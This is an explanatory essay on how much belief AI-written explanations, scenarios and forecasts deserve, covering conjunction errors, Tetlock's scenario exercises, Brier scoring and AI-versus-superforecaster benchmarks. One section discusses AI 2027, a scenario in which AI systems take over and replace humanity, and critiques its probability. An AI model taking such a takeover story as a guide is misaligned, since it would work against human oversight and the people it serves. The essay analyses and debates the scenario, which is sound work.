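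Detail can also expose a mistake that a vaguer explanation would hide. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim's experiment contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. According to another, skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

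Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and disproved the answer. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so some of the difference may come from the particular questions. Friedman and colleagues found a similar tendency. They created wrong answers by keeping the correct reasoning and changing only the conclusion, and participants often followed the conclusion anyway.

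### When explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Each group of 20 saw either the answers alone or the answers with one form of help.

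| What students saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made students more likely to follow it when it was right and to correct it when it was wrong. Students who saw them were also the only group to do better than the model, which got 60% of the questions right. This is what we would expect if detail is good evidence, and the gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant.

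The gain in catching mistakes is less certain. It comes from four questions, on which students who saw explanations found the right answer 38 times out of 80, compared with 22 for students who saw only the model's answer. The paper also reports the same test statistic for this measure and for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. Even with the best form of help, students missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

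Other evidence on the LSAT is less encouraging. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a model's help improved people's accuracy by 10%. But when half of the model's answers were wrong, people with its help did 4% worse than the model alone.

One likely reason for Cohen's result is that readers could check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each sentence of an explanation with the passage. Readers of Kim's explanations needed a source to check Brazil's population, unless the numbers in the explanation contradicted the answer. Many of these experiments use questions that readers can't answer alone because, as Palod and colleagues point out, people who can solve a problem themselves don't need the explanation. But readers who can't answer a question may also be unable to check the explanation, so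 these experiments may underestimate how much explanations help people who know the subject.

Explanations did not help people with visual puzzles, even though these puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them. Cohen and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people had to find the missing picture in a pattern. In the first, 27 students got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. In the second, with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that comparing words with pictures is harder than comparing words with words.

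The readers' ability and motivation may matter, but they cannot explain the difference between the logic questions and the puzzles. In all three experiments, the researchers recruited science and engineering students through university mailing lists and paid them for each correct answer. The logic experiment had no group without AI help, so we don't know how well its students would have done alone.

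The explanations also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the answer it chose. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, including how it related to the argument. Explaining every option gives readers reasons to consider the other answers, so these explanations are closer to the two-sided ones that Palod and colleagues also tested than to an ordinary chatbot's defense of its own answer. This difference could account for much of the improvement in catching mistakes.

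The probabilities in the LSAT experiment came from the same request, but they were a poor guide to which answers to doubt because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Steyvers and his coauthors got better results from confidence wording because they matched it to probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered, because the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed together. A direct test would give the same LSAT questions and answers to students with and without training in logic. Half of each group would see an explanation of only the model's chosen answer, and the other half would see an explanation of every option. If explaining only the chosen answer also helped students catch mistakes, ordinary explanations would be useful evidence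 when readers can check them. If only the explanations of every option helped, the benefit would come from comparing the alternatives.

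## How much belief detailed scenarios deserve

Researchers usually can't compare people's belief in a scenario with the truth, because a scenario about 2030, unlike a law school admission test, has no answer key until 2030. They can check whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other, and whether working through scenarios improves forecasts that can soon be checked against events.

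### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made both checks for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts. They typically divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes generally forecast better than hedgehogs.

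Tetlock also put some of his experts through scenario exercises, which consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. In one exercise, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts considered whether Canada would break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they first judged the basic outcomes, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They then judged many specific paths, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

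Support theory predicts an excess of this kind when people judge the parts of a possibility one at a time. Econlib (2006) quotes Tetlock's explanation that as the stories become more specific and vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". In the chapter-by-chapter review *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the inflation got worse as scenarios became more detailed. It was also greater for experts than for people judging outside their field, and greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

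People commonly finish exercises like this by rescaling their probabilities to total 1. The results are then consistent but may still be distorted. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 0.70 probability of surviving and a 0.30 probability of breaking up. After thinking through four separate routes to a breakup, the expert gives them 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.28, which add up to 0.88, and still gives survival 0.70. The total is now 1.58, and dividing everything by that leaves survival at 0.44 and breakup at 0.56. The expert now thinks Canada will probably break up, despite having learned nothing new about Canada.

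Something similar seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that, after rescaling, they tended not to return to their original probabilities, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the hedgehogs' scores stayed the same because hedgehogs tended to reject any scenario that didn't fit their theories.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the excess probability. LeCompte describes the evidence for the loss as limited, and Econlib mentions only two topics, Canada and the Japanese economy. The same shift in forecasts would have looked like insight if Canada had broken up, whereas probabilities that add up to 1.58 are a mistake whatever happens.

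Scenario exercises don't always do this damage. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (2019) notes that later research, some of it by Tetlock himself, found that training forecasters to generate scenarios helped somewhat. The training in one forecasting tournament taught people to draw decision trees and warned them not to predict too much change or give probabilities that total more than 1.

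### What a single story does

Tetlock's experts had to put a number on every branch, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the future may read only one scenario. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2017) ran three field experiments on how scenarios affect experts' judgments of long-range investments. Experts viewed an investment more favorably if it was useful in the scenario they were considering, and less favorably if it was not. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall.

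The effects of contrasting scenarios can therefore cancel out, while a single scenario shifts its reader's beliefs in one direction. That shift is sometimes justified, because an expert may learn from a scenario that an investment would fail in circumstances nobody had considered. But the scenario is no evidence that those circumstances will arise, so it gives the reader no reason to become more confident that they will.

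More elaborate causal stories do not always have more influence. Derbyshire and colleagues found that participants gave similar extreme values whether the word was "probable" or "plausible". The study also varied how complicated the story was. Its 264 participants studied diagrams of the forces behind coronavirus deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Each person saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other, with more causes and more links between them. Participants rated the simple coronavirus diagram 3.61 out of 7 for complexity and the complex one 5.11, but complexity had no significant effect on the distance between the high and low values they gave.

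The researchers had expected complex diagrams to widen that distance, because more causes leave more room for surprises. They suggest that opposing effects may have canceled out, or that complexity doesn't matter here. Estimates varied so much between people that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also measured the range of values people would consider, and someone can consider a wide range without believing any particular story. A diagram of causes also lacks the characters and motives of a written scenario.

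Participants' answers for "probable" and "plausible" did not match perfectly either. For house prices, the gap between high and low values averaged roughly £91,000 with "plausible" and £76,000 with "probable". That difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test the paper used, but would not be on the stricter two-sided test. When participants answered questions about what "plausible" meant, the items about a compelling story and coherent causes formed a separate group from the items about being likely to happen. People may therefore be able to tell a compelling story from a likely one when they think about definitions, even if they give similar numbers for both.

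### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future, published in 2025 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. People wrote it, not a language model. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of increasingly capable AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story has two endings, and in the darker one AI systems take over the world and replace humanity. It comes with graphs, citations and technical appendices. It reached a large audience, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

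The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the vividness is doing most of the work. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares the story to the Linda problem and calls it a chain of long shots. To show how quickly these compound, he supposes that the dark ending needs eight conditions, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity:

$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

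Marcus concludes that the probability is "indistinguishable from zero".

The conjunction rule supports his general point, but the tiny result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have been met. The result is then

$$0.05 \times 0.5^7 \approx 0.0004$$

or about 1 in 2,560. This is still small, but it is ten million times Marcus's figure. The second assumption is closer to how the story works, since each AI system in it helps to build the next one.

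Marcus argues that a delay in any step pushes back every later step, while a step that never happens makes the whole scenario fail. A delay makes the scenario false as written, but a reader who wants to know whether AI could escape human control may not care whether it happens in 2027 or 2032.

Some of Marcus's doubts now look weaker. He thought AI agents able to help with AI research would probably remain demonstrations in need of debugging for years. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by the research organization METR of how long a software task can be before leading models fail about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. A 5% chance of rapid progress in agents now looks much too low. The measurements don't show whether AI systems would want to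 replace humanity, which is another of the conditions.

Marcus thinks the appendix on coding in *AI 2027* makes a decent case that AI *could* become superhuman at coding by 2027, although only one of its three forecasts gives that even a 50% chance. The main story then adds machines with drives of their own, particular political decisions and a takeover, none of which follows from good coding. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of bundling in *Burdensome Details*. *AI 2027* argued that 2027 was a plausible year for superintelligence to arrive, but did not treat it as the median estimate.

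Even the coding forecast rests partly on an assumption that is hard to see in its graphs. The forecasters started from the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, which they put at 15 minutes. They gave roughly 40% of the weight to a curve in which this length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then

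$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1} = 45 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$$

Ten doublings take about 29 months and lengthen tasks from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks. But the total time never passes 45 months, however many doublings are added, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years.

The starting point therefore makes little difference. If AI could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 extra doublings to reach 256 hours, but on this curve they would take only about 15 extra months. The line's steep rise before 2030 comes mostly from the 10%.

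One reason the forecasters gave for expecting acceleration was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 to 2025, compared with 7 months for 2019 to 2025. But that finding rested on few data points, and it fits many other curves, including one that speeds up once and then stays at the new rate. The original model treated the 10% as certain, while a later version allowed for uncertainty about it. Progress since then has been at least as fast as the curve's starting rate, so the forecasters may have been right to expect a rapid rise. But a reader in 2025 had little reason to trust that particular curve.

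A dramatic public reaction is weak evidence that readers believed a scenario too much. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a human-written memo that it labeled a scenario and not a prediction. The stock market fell afterwards, but other news may have contributed. Even investors who sold because of the memo may not have believed it. Some may have thought a bad outcome slightly more likely than before, and others may have expected everyone else to sell.

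### Scenarios as tests of a plan

Scenarios can be useful without being probable. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. For example, some advise the United States to win a race with China to build AI that matches human abilities. Anyone writing that story has to decide what the United States does after it wins. If China is a year behind, the advice doesn't specify how the American government should use that year.

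The group found a gap in its own plans this way while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either builds a superhuman coder. The writers realized that neither country could easily trust such an agreement without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent program to develop it, and this changed which policies they considered most important.

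A detailed scenario can help test a policy even if its details are unlikely. If nobody can write a believable path from the policy to a good result, that counts against the policy, but a believable path is much weaker evidence in its favor. The AI Futures Project compares such a path to the blueprint a construction firm submits with a bid, which a client should require but which shouldn't win the contract on its own. The path may be even weaker evidence when a language model writes it, because a model can quickly produce a plausible-sounding path for a bad plan as well as a good one.

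The group admits that scenarios can also mislead their writers. A scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and it would be awkward to write that the government takes over AI development "with 38% probability". Writing a story can make them more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. A future they have described in detail is also easier to imagine, so it may seem more likely. The group recommends policies that would work in many different futures, because even a best guess "might still not be that likely".

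Governments use scenarios to check how a policy would perform in different futures. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is limited, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all mental tasks and some systems pose severe risks. The report describes the scenarios as "not predictions" and does not estimate how likely they are.

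Readers shouldn't take the office's scenarios as the five most likely futures, because of how it chose them. For the first set, written in 2023, it identified five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set adds a sixth uncertainty but uses largely the same method. Its futures also overlap, and they all leave out intervention by the British government, which a real forecast would have to include.

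The report does make some predictions, but it lists them separately from its five stories. One prediction is that AI systems will probably be more autonomous by 2030. A reader can judge that claim on its evidence without believing any of the stories.

Still, the label may not stop people from treating the scenarios as forecasts. The report repeatedly calls its futures "plausible", and the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests that many readers will take this to mean close to "probable".

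There is some evidence that scenarios improve decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Those given scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that worked across the full range of possibilities. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases.

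Whether that attention is worthwhile depends on what is given up for it. A strategy that protects a fishery from every possible disaster may sacrifice a large catch in ordinary years. Officials have to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future, and it's hard to see how they could without at least a rough sense of which futures are more likely. The Government Office for Science may be right that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, but officials still have to make that decision.

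### When a model imagines the extreme case

The experiments so far did not test stories written by language models, so applying their results to chatbots requires some caution. Models also make errors of their own. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* reports that agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, sometimes gave events too low a probability. The agents imagined the most extreme version of an event, correctly explained why it was unlikely, and then gave that low probability to the event as a whole.

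One question was whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The agent gave this a 15% chance. Its reasons included Venezuela's air defenses and analysts' view that there were too few American troops for a full-scale invasion. These were good reasons to doubt a major attack, but the question covered any strike. On December 24 the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, so the answer was yes.

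Another question was whether international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear facility other than Bushehr in the last three months of 2025. The agent put the probability at 7%, because Iran had broken off cooperation and the diplomatic situation was getting worse. But most of the dispute concerned the sites bombed that June, and inspectors had been quietly visiting undamaged ones since August.

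In both cases the agent judged a broad event by one narrow version of it. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 5% and the chance of only a minor strike is 20%. The chance of any strike is then 25%, but a forecaster who thinks only about the major attack will say 5%. People made a similar mistake in experiments by Sloman and his coauthors, when a list of unusual examples drew their attention away from the usual ones.

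These cases do not show how often the problem occurs. FutureSearch calls it a niche failure and accepts that any missed forecast can look foolish in hindsight, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen. Its research paper offers better evidence. Expert human forecasters identified the pattern, and a stronger forecasting system found errors using only information available beforehand.

Readers of a model's scenario can therefore believe too little as well as too much. If a chatbot describes the most dramatic version of a trade war and calls it unlikely, a reader may stop worrying about modest tariffs, which are much more likely. FutureSearch advises users to specify the range of outcomes they have in mind.

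### Evaluating a scenario step by step

Suppose a warehouse owner asks a chatbot about the future of the local container port. The chatbot replies that the port will handle fewer containers in 2028 than in 2026. It also predicts that a rival terminal will open in early 2027, the port's largest customer will move there within a year, the port will cut its fees in response, and its dockworkers will go on strike. The chatbot adds that traffic at the port has already fallen for two quarters in a row.

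The owner should first separate the core claim, that traffic will be lower in 2028 than in 2026, from the details. The terminal, the customer, the fees and the strike are narrowing details. The recent fall in traffic is a supporting detail, which the owner can check against the port's published figures.

Say the figures confirm it. Before reading the scenario, the owner gave the core claim a credence of 0.40. In 100 comparable cases, that would mean 40 ports whose traffic declined and 60 whose traffic did not. If a two-quarter fall came before 60% of the declines and 30% of the other cases, it would appear in 24 of the 40 and 18 of the 60. The owner's credence should rise to

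$$\frac{24}{24 + 18} \approx 0.57$$

The owner already knew about the rival terminal, so reading about it again adds no evidence. A confirmed report that it was under construction would give further evidence to someone who hadn't heard of it.

The next step is to estimate how likely each condition in the full story is, given the earlier ones and the recent fall in traffic.

| Condition | Probability given the earlier ones | Probability of the story so far |
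|---|---|---|
| Rival terminal opens in early 2027 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Largest customer moves there within a year | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Port cuts its fees | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Dockworkers strike | 0.40 | 0.084 |
| Traffic is lower in 2028 than in 2026 | 0.95 | 0.080 |

The full story has a probability of 0.08, about a seventh that of the core claim. The recent fall in traffic supports the core claim, but it is little evidence of whether dockworkers will strike. It may make a fee cut a little more likely, but the owner should judge that separately and not believe everything else in the story more because there is good evidence for the decline.

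Traffic can also fall in other ways, for example if the terminal opens six months late or a recession reduces trade everywhere. The owner can check the estimate for the core claim by including those routes. The first two conditions are both met with a probability of 0.35. Suppose traffic then declines 90% of the time, and 40% of the time otherwise:

$$0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.65 \times 0.4 = 0.575$$

That is close to the 0.57 from the other method. If the two results had been far apart, the owner would have needed to recheck at least one of their estimates.

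Errors in the estimates matter more for some purposes than for others. If the chance of a strike were 0.80 instead of 0.40, the probability of the full story would double to 0.16, but the probability that traffic will fall would barely change. An owner deciding whether to expand the warehouse needs the probability that traffic will fall and can ignore the strike.

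## How specific AI forecasts should be judged

Someone who writes a story about 2028 can usually claim afterwards that it was roughly right. A forecast leaves less room for argument if it states a probability and a date on which anyone can look up the answer. If a chatbot gives a 57% chance that a port will handle fewer containers in 2028 than in 2026, the port's published figures will show early in 2029 whether it did. One such result proves little, but the results of a few hundred forecasts are evidence of how much belief the next one deserves.

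### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the *Brier score*. They take the difference between each probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, square it, and average the results over all N forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. A forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

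The score penalizes a narrow forecast that gets too much probability. The full story about the port, with the rival terminal, the fee cut and the strike, had a probability of 0.08. Suppose a chatbot gives it 0.40. In 100 comparable cases the story would come true 8 times, so the chatbot's average score would be

$$0.08 \times (0.40 - 1)^2 + 0.92 \times (0.40 - 0)^2 = 0.176$$

A forecaster who says 0.08 would average 0.074. The difference is 0.102, the square of the gap between 0.40 and 0.08. In general, a wrong probability worsens the average score by the square of its distance from the right one.

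A low score can reflect easy questions rather than skill. A forecaster who correctly gives the port's core claim a probability of 0.57 would average 0.245, much worse than the 0.074 for the unlikely story, because a nearly even question is harder to predict. Comparing forecasters' scores is fair only if they answer the same questions or someone adjusts the scores for difficulty.

### AI forecasters and skilled people

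The usual human standard is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

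The gap between AI systems and superforecasters may have closed sooner. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute said the same of several systems, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

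Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute extrapolates from them to newer questions and accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

Another objection is that forecasters receive the current market price on the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and similar platforms. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore have scored very well on these questions, so matching superforecasters on them is weak evidence of independent judgment.

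Live contests avoid the old human baseline. They also keep information about the outcome from leaking into a model's research, which can happen when models are tested on questions that have already resolved. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus gives this risk as a reason to distrust many claims of parity between AI and human forecasters. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

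A score of zero there means the two teams did equally well. The bot team scored between −8.9 and −20.0 in four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest season, a difference far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots, a bot led on August 20 and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best people.

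The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Most of these systems are specialized, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots are about six months behind them.

Alexander also describes areas where AI systems have a worse record, including conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is *if* a certain party wins an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. This matters for scenarios because every step after the first is a conditional forecast. A system with an excellent record of forecasting whether port traffic will fall can still have a poor record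 of forecasting whether dockworkers will strike if the port cuts its fees.

Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor, but these have expected too little of it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one.

### Whether models break the conjunction rule

A forecaster can be accurate on separate questions and still give answers that contradict each other. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev for conjunction errors. Jev is a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use, instead of writing text. The researchers asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group.

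Jev was right in all 500 trials of the standard version, which follows the Linda problem. On an edited version it was wrong in all 500 trials and gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%. Jev may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it, although the researchers note that the result doesn't prove this.

Five hundred trials of one question show that a model answers it consistently, but they don't measure how often the model breaks the rule on other questions. The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It got eleven scenarios right every time and nine wrong every time. In two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The 54% figure depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote, but Jev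 clearly doesn't apply the rule reliably.

Chatbots may do better than people, and at least one does. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used an earlier study in which Americans judged the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in 2020. They gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

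People rated a combination of events, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than at least one of the events alone in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. People often rated the combination as more likely than each event alone, which GPT-5 almost never did.

GPT-5's error rate might be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for quick, intuitive answers and showed it only its last seven answers. It may also have been trained on the election results, although its average forecast favored Trump in Georgia, which Biden won. GPT-5 still made the error in nearly one in five cases, so a reader can't assume that a chatbot has lowered its probability enough for each added detail.

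### Checking related answers against each other

Readers can find some errors in a forecast before the outcome is known. If a chatbot gives a brewery a 0.30 chance of being sold this year and a 0.40 chance of being sold this year to a foreign company, at least one number is wrong, because a sale to a foreign company is also a sale.

The contradiction also guarantees that the chatbot scores worse than it could have. The table shows the total squared error for the two forecasts, and the total if both are replaced with 0.35.

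| What happens | Error with 0.30 and 0.40 | Error with 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to a foreign company | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Sold to a domestic company | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not sold | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The consistent pair does better in every case. It may still be a bad forecast, since the check can't show what the right probability is.

Several other checks work the same way. The probabilities that the brewery will and won't be sold must add up to 1. A sale by December must be at least as likely as a sale by June, and a price above $50 million can't be more likely than a price above $40 million. A user should ask these questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers can adjust the later ones to fit.

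The experiment with GPT-5 shows why one check isn't enough. GPT-5's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state added up to almost exactly 1, whereas people's totals were off by 0.25 on average, but it still broke the conjunction rule. The order of the questions may partly explain both results. GPT-5 gave all six single-state answers at the start, when it could still see the earlier ones, and most of the questions about combinations came after those answers had dropped out of its seven-answer memory.

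### Forecasts written as fiction

A user can also ask for a forecast in the form of a story. An earlier experiment suggested this might help, because GPT-4 was good at naming Grammy winners when it wrote a scene about a family watching the ceremony. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested the idea on 12 models and 334 questions from Metaculus, using two prompts with the same news summaries. The direct prompt asked for a probability, while the fictional prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened.

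Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script. The Brier score of the best one, OpenAI's o3, rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-v3's rose from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On a second set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did worse.

With the fictional script, two Claude models also underestimated some events, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The direct prompt included instructions to weigh reasons for and against and to give a range first, while the fictional prompt described the two experts as never wrong. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't isolate fiction as the cause. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the results give users a reason to ask for a probability directly rather than take one from a story.

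### Fast growth and sudden change

Better models generally make better forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly stop growing, such as epidemic cases or house prices in a bubble.

The researchers asked for a range of values instead of a single probability. A model might give a 10% chance of fewer than 100 cases and a 90% chance of fewer than 20,000. Here, 100 and 20,000 are the 10% and 90% *quantiles*. They scored the whole range with a measure that in effect combines the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

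Researchers tested models on 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, showing them the first 12 weeks of each. More capable models tended to make more accurate forecasts two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64) but less accurate ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The same reversal appeared in simulated strategy games.

The 90% quantile was the main cause. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it, so their upper limits rose steeply while their lower limits stayed about the same. The penalty for a 90% quantile is one-tenth of its distance from the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine-tenths if the outcome is higher.

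| 90% quantile | Penalty if there are 200 cases | Penalty if there are 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 12,600 |
| 20,000 | 1,980 | 500 |

The higher limit helps the forecast a lot if growth continues and hurts it moderately if growth stops. With these numbers, the forecast with the higher limit is better only if there is more than about a 14% chance that cases reach 15,000. In the measles data, most seasons were ordinary and cases stayed far below the high limits, so those limits made the forecasts worse overall.

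Merrill and colleagues tested whether fast growth was responsible by comparing simulated epidemics with series that grew linearly before a similar fall. More capable models did worse on the epidemics (−0.62) and better on the linear-growth series (+0.61).

Yes-or-no questions can hide the problem. Two models may both give a 40% chance of more than 500 cases, even though one has an upper limit of 1,000 and the other 20,000. On the yes-or-no questions about the strategy games, more capable models did better. ForecastBench has used yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add quantile questions in fall 2026.

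It's unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the housing, hyperinflation and COVID-19 examples because growth had stopped in them, but they did not choose the measles seasons that way. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6. Telling models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified nearly all the crises when asked.

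In one case, Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but followed the trend anyway and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. A reader would have found the right warning in the explanation, but the warning had hardly affected the estimate.

### How people use AI forecasts

An early experiment found that AI help improved people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a chatbot. One group used an assistant told to forecast like a superforecaster. Another used an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

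Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. People who could ask questions and get facts apparently benefited even when the assistant was overconfident. But the assistants supplied numbers, reasons and conversation together, so the experiment can't show which of these helped, or whether the reasons made people trust the numbers too much.

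The experiment by Marusich and colleagues comes closest to a separate test. In it, explanations made people rely more on GPT-4o's predictions without making them more accurate. But those predictions were simple verdicts, not probabilities of future events. To measure how much belief a story adds, a study would have to give people the same probability for a real future event with and without the story, and none of these studies did.

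Newer evidence about how people use AI forecasts is mostly anecdotal. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes specialized forecasting systems as similar to other chatbots, but slower and more expensive because they do more research. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believed it, but people with such results are more likely to talk about their trading than people who lost money. Such a trader can also act on the forecast probability alone and ignore the reasons given for it.

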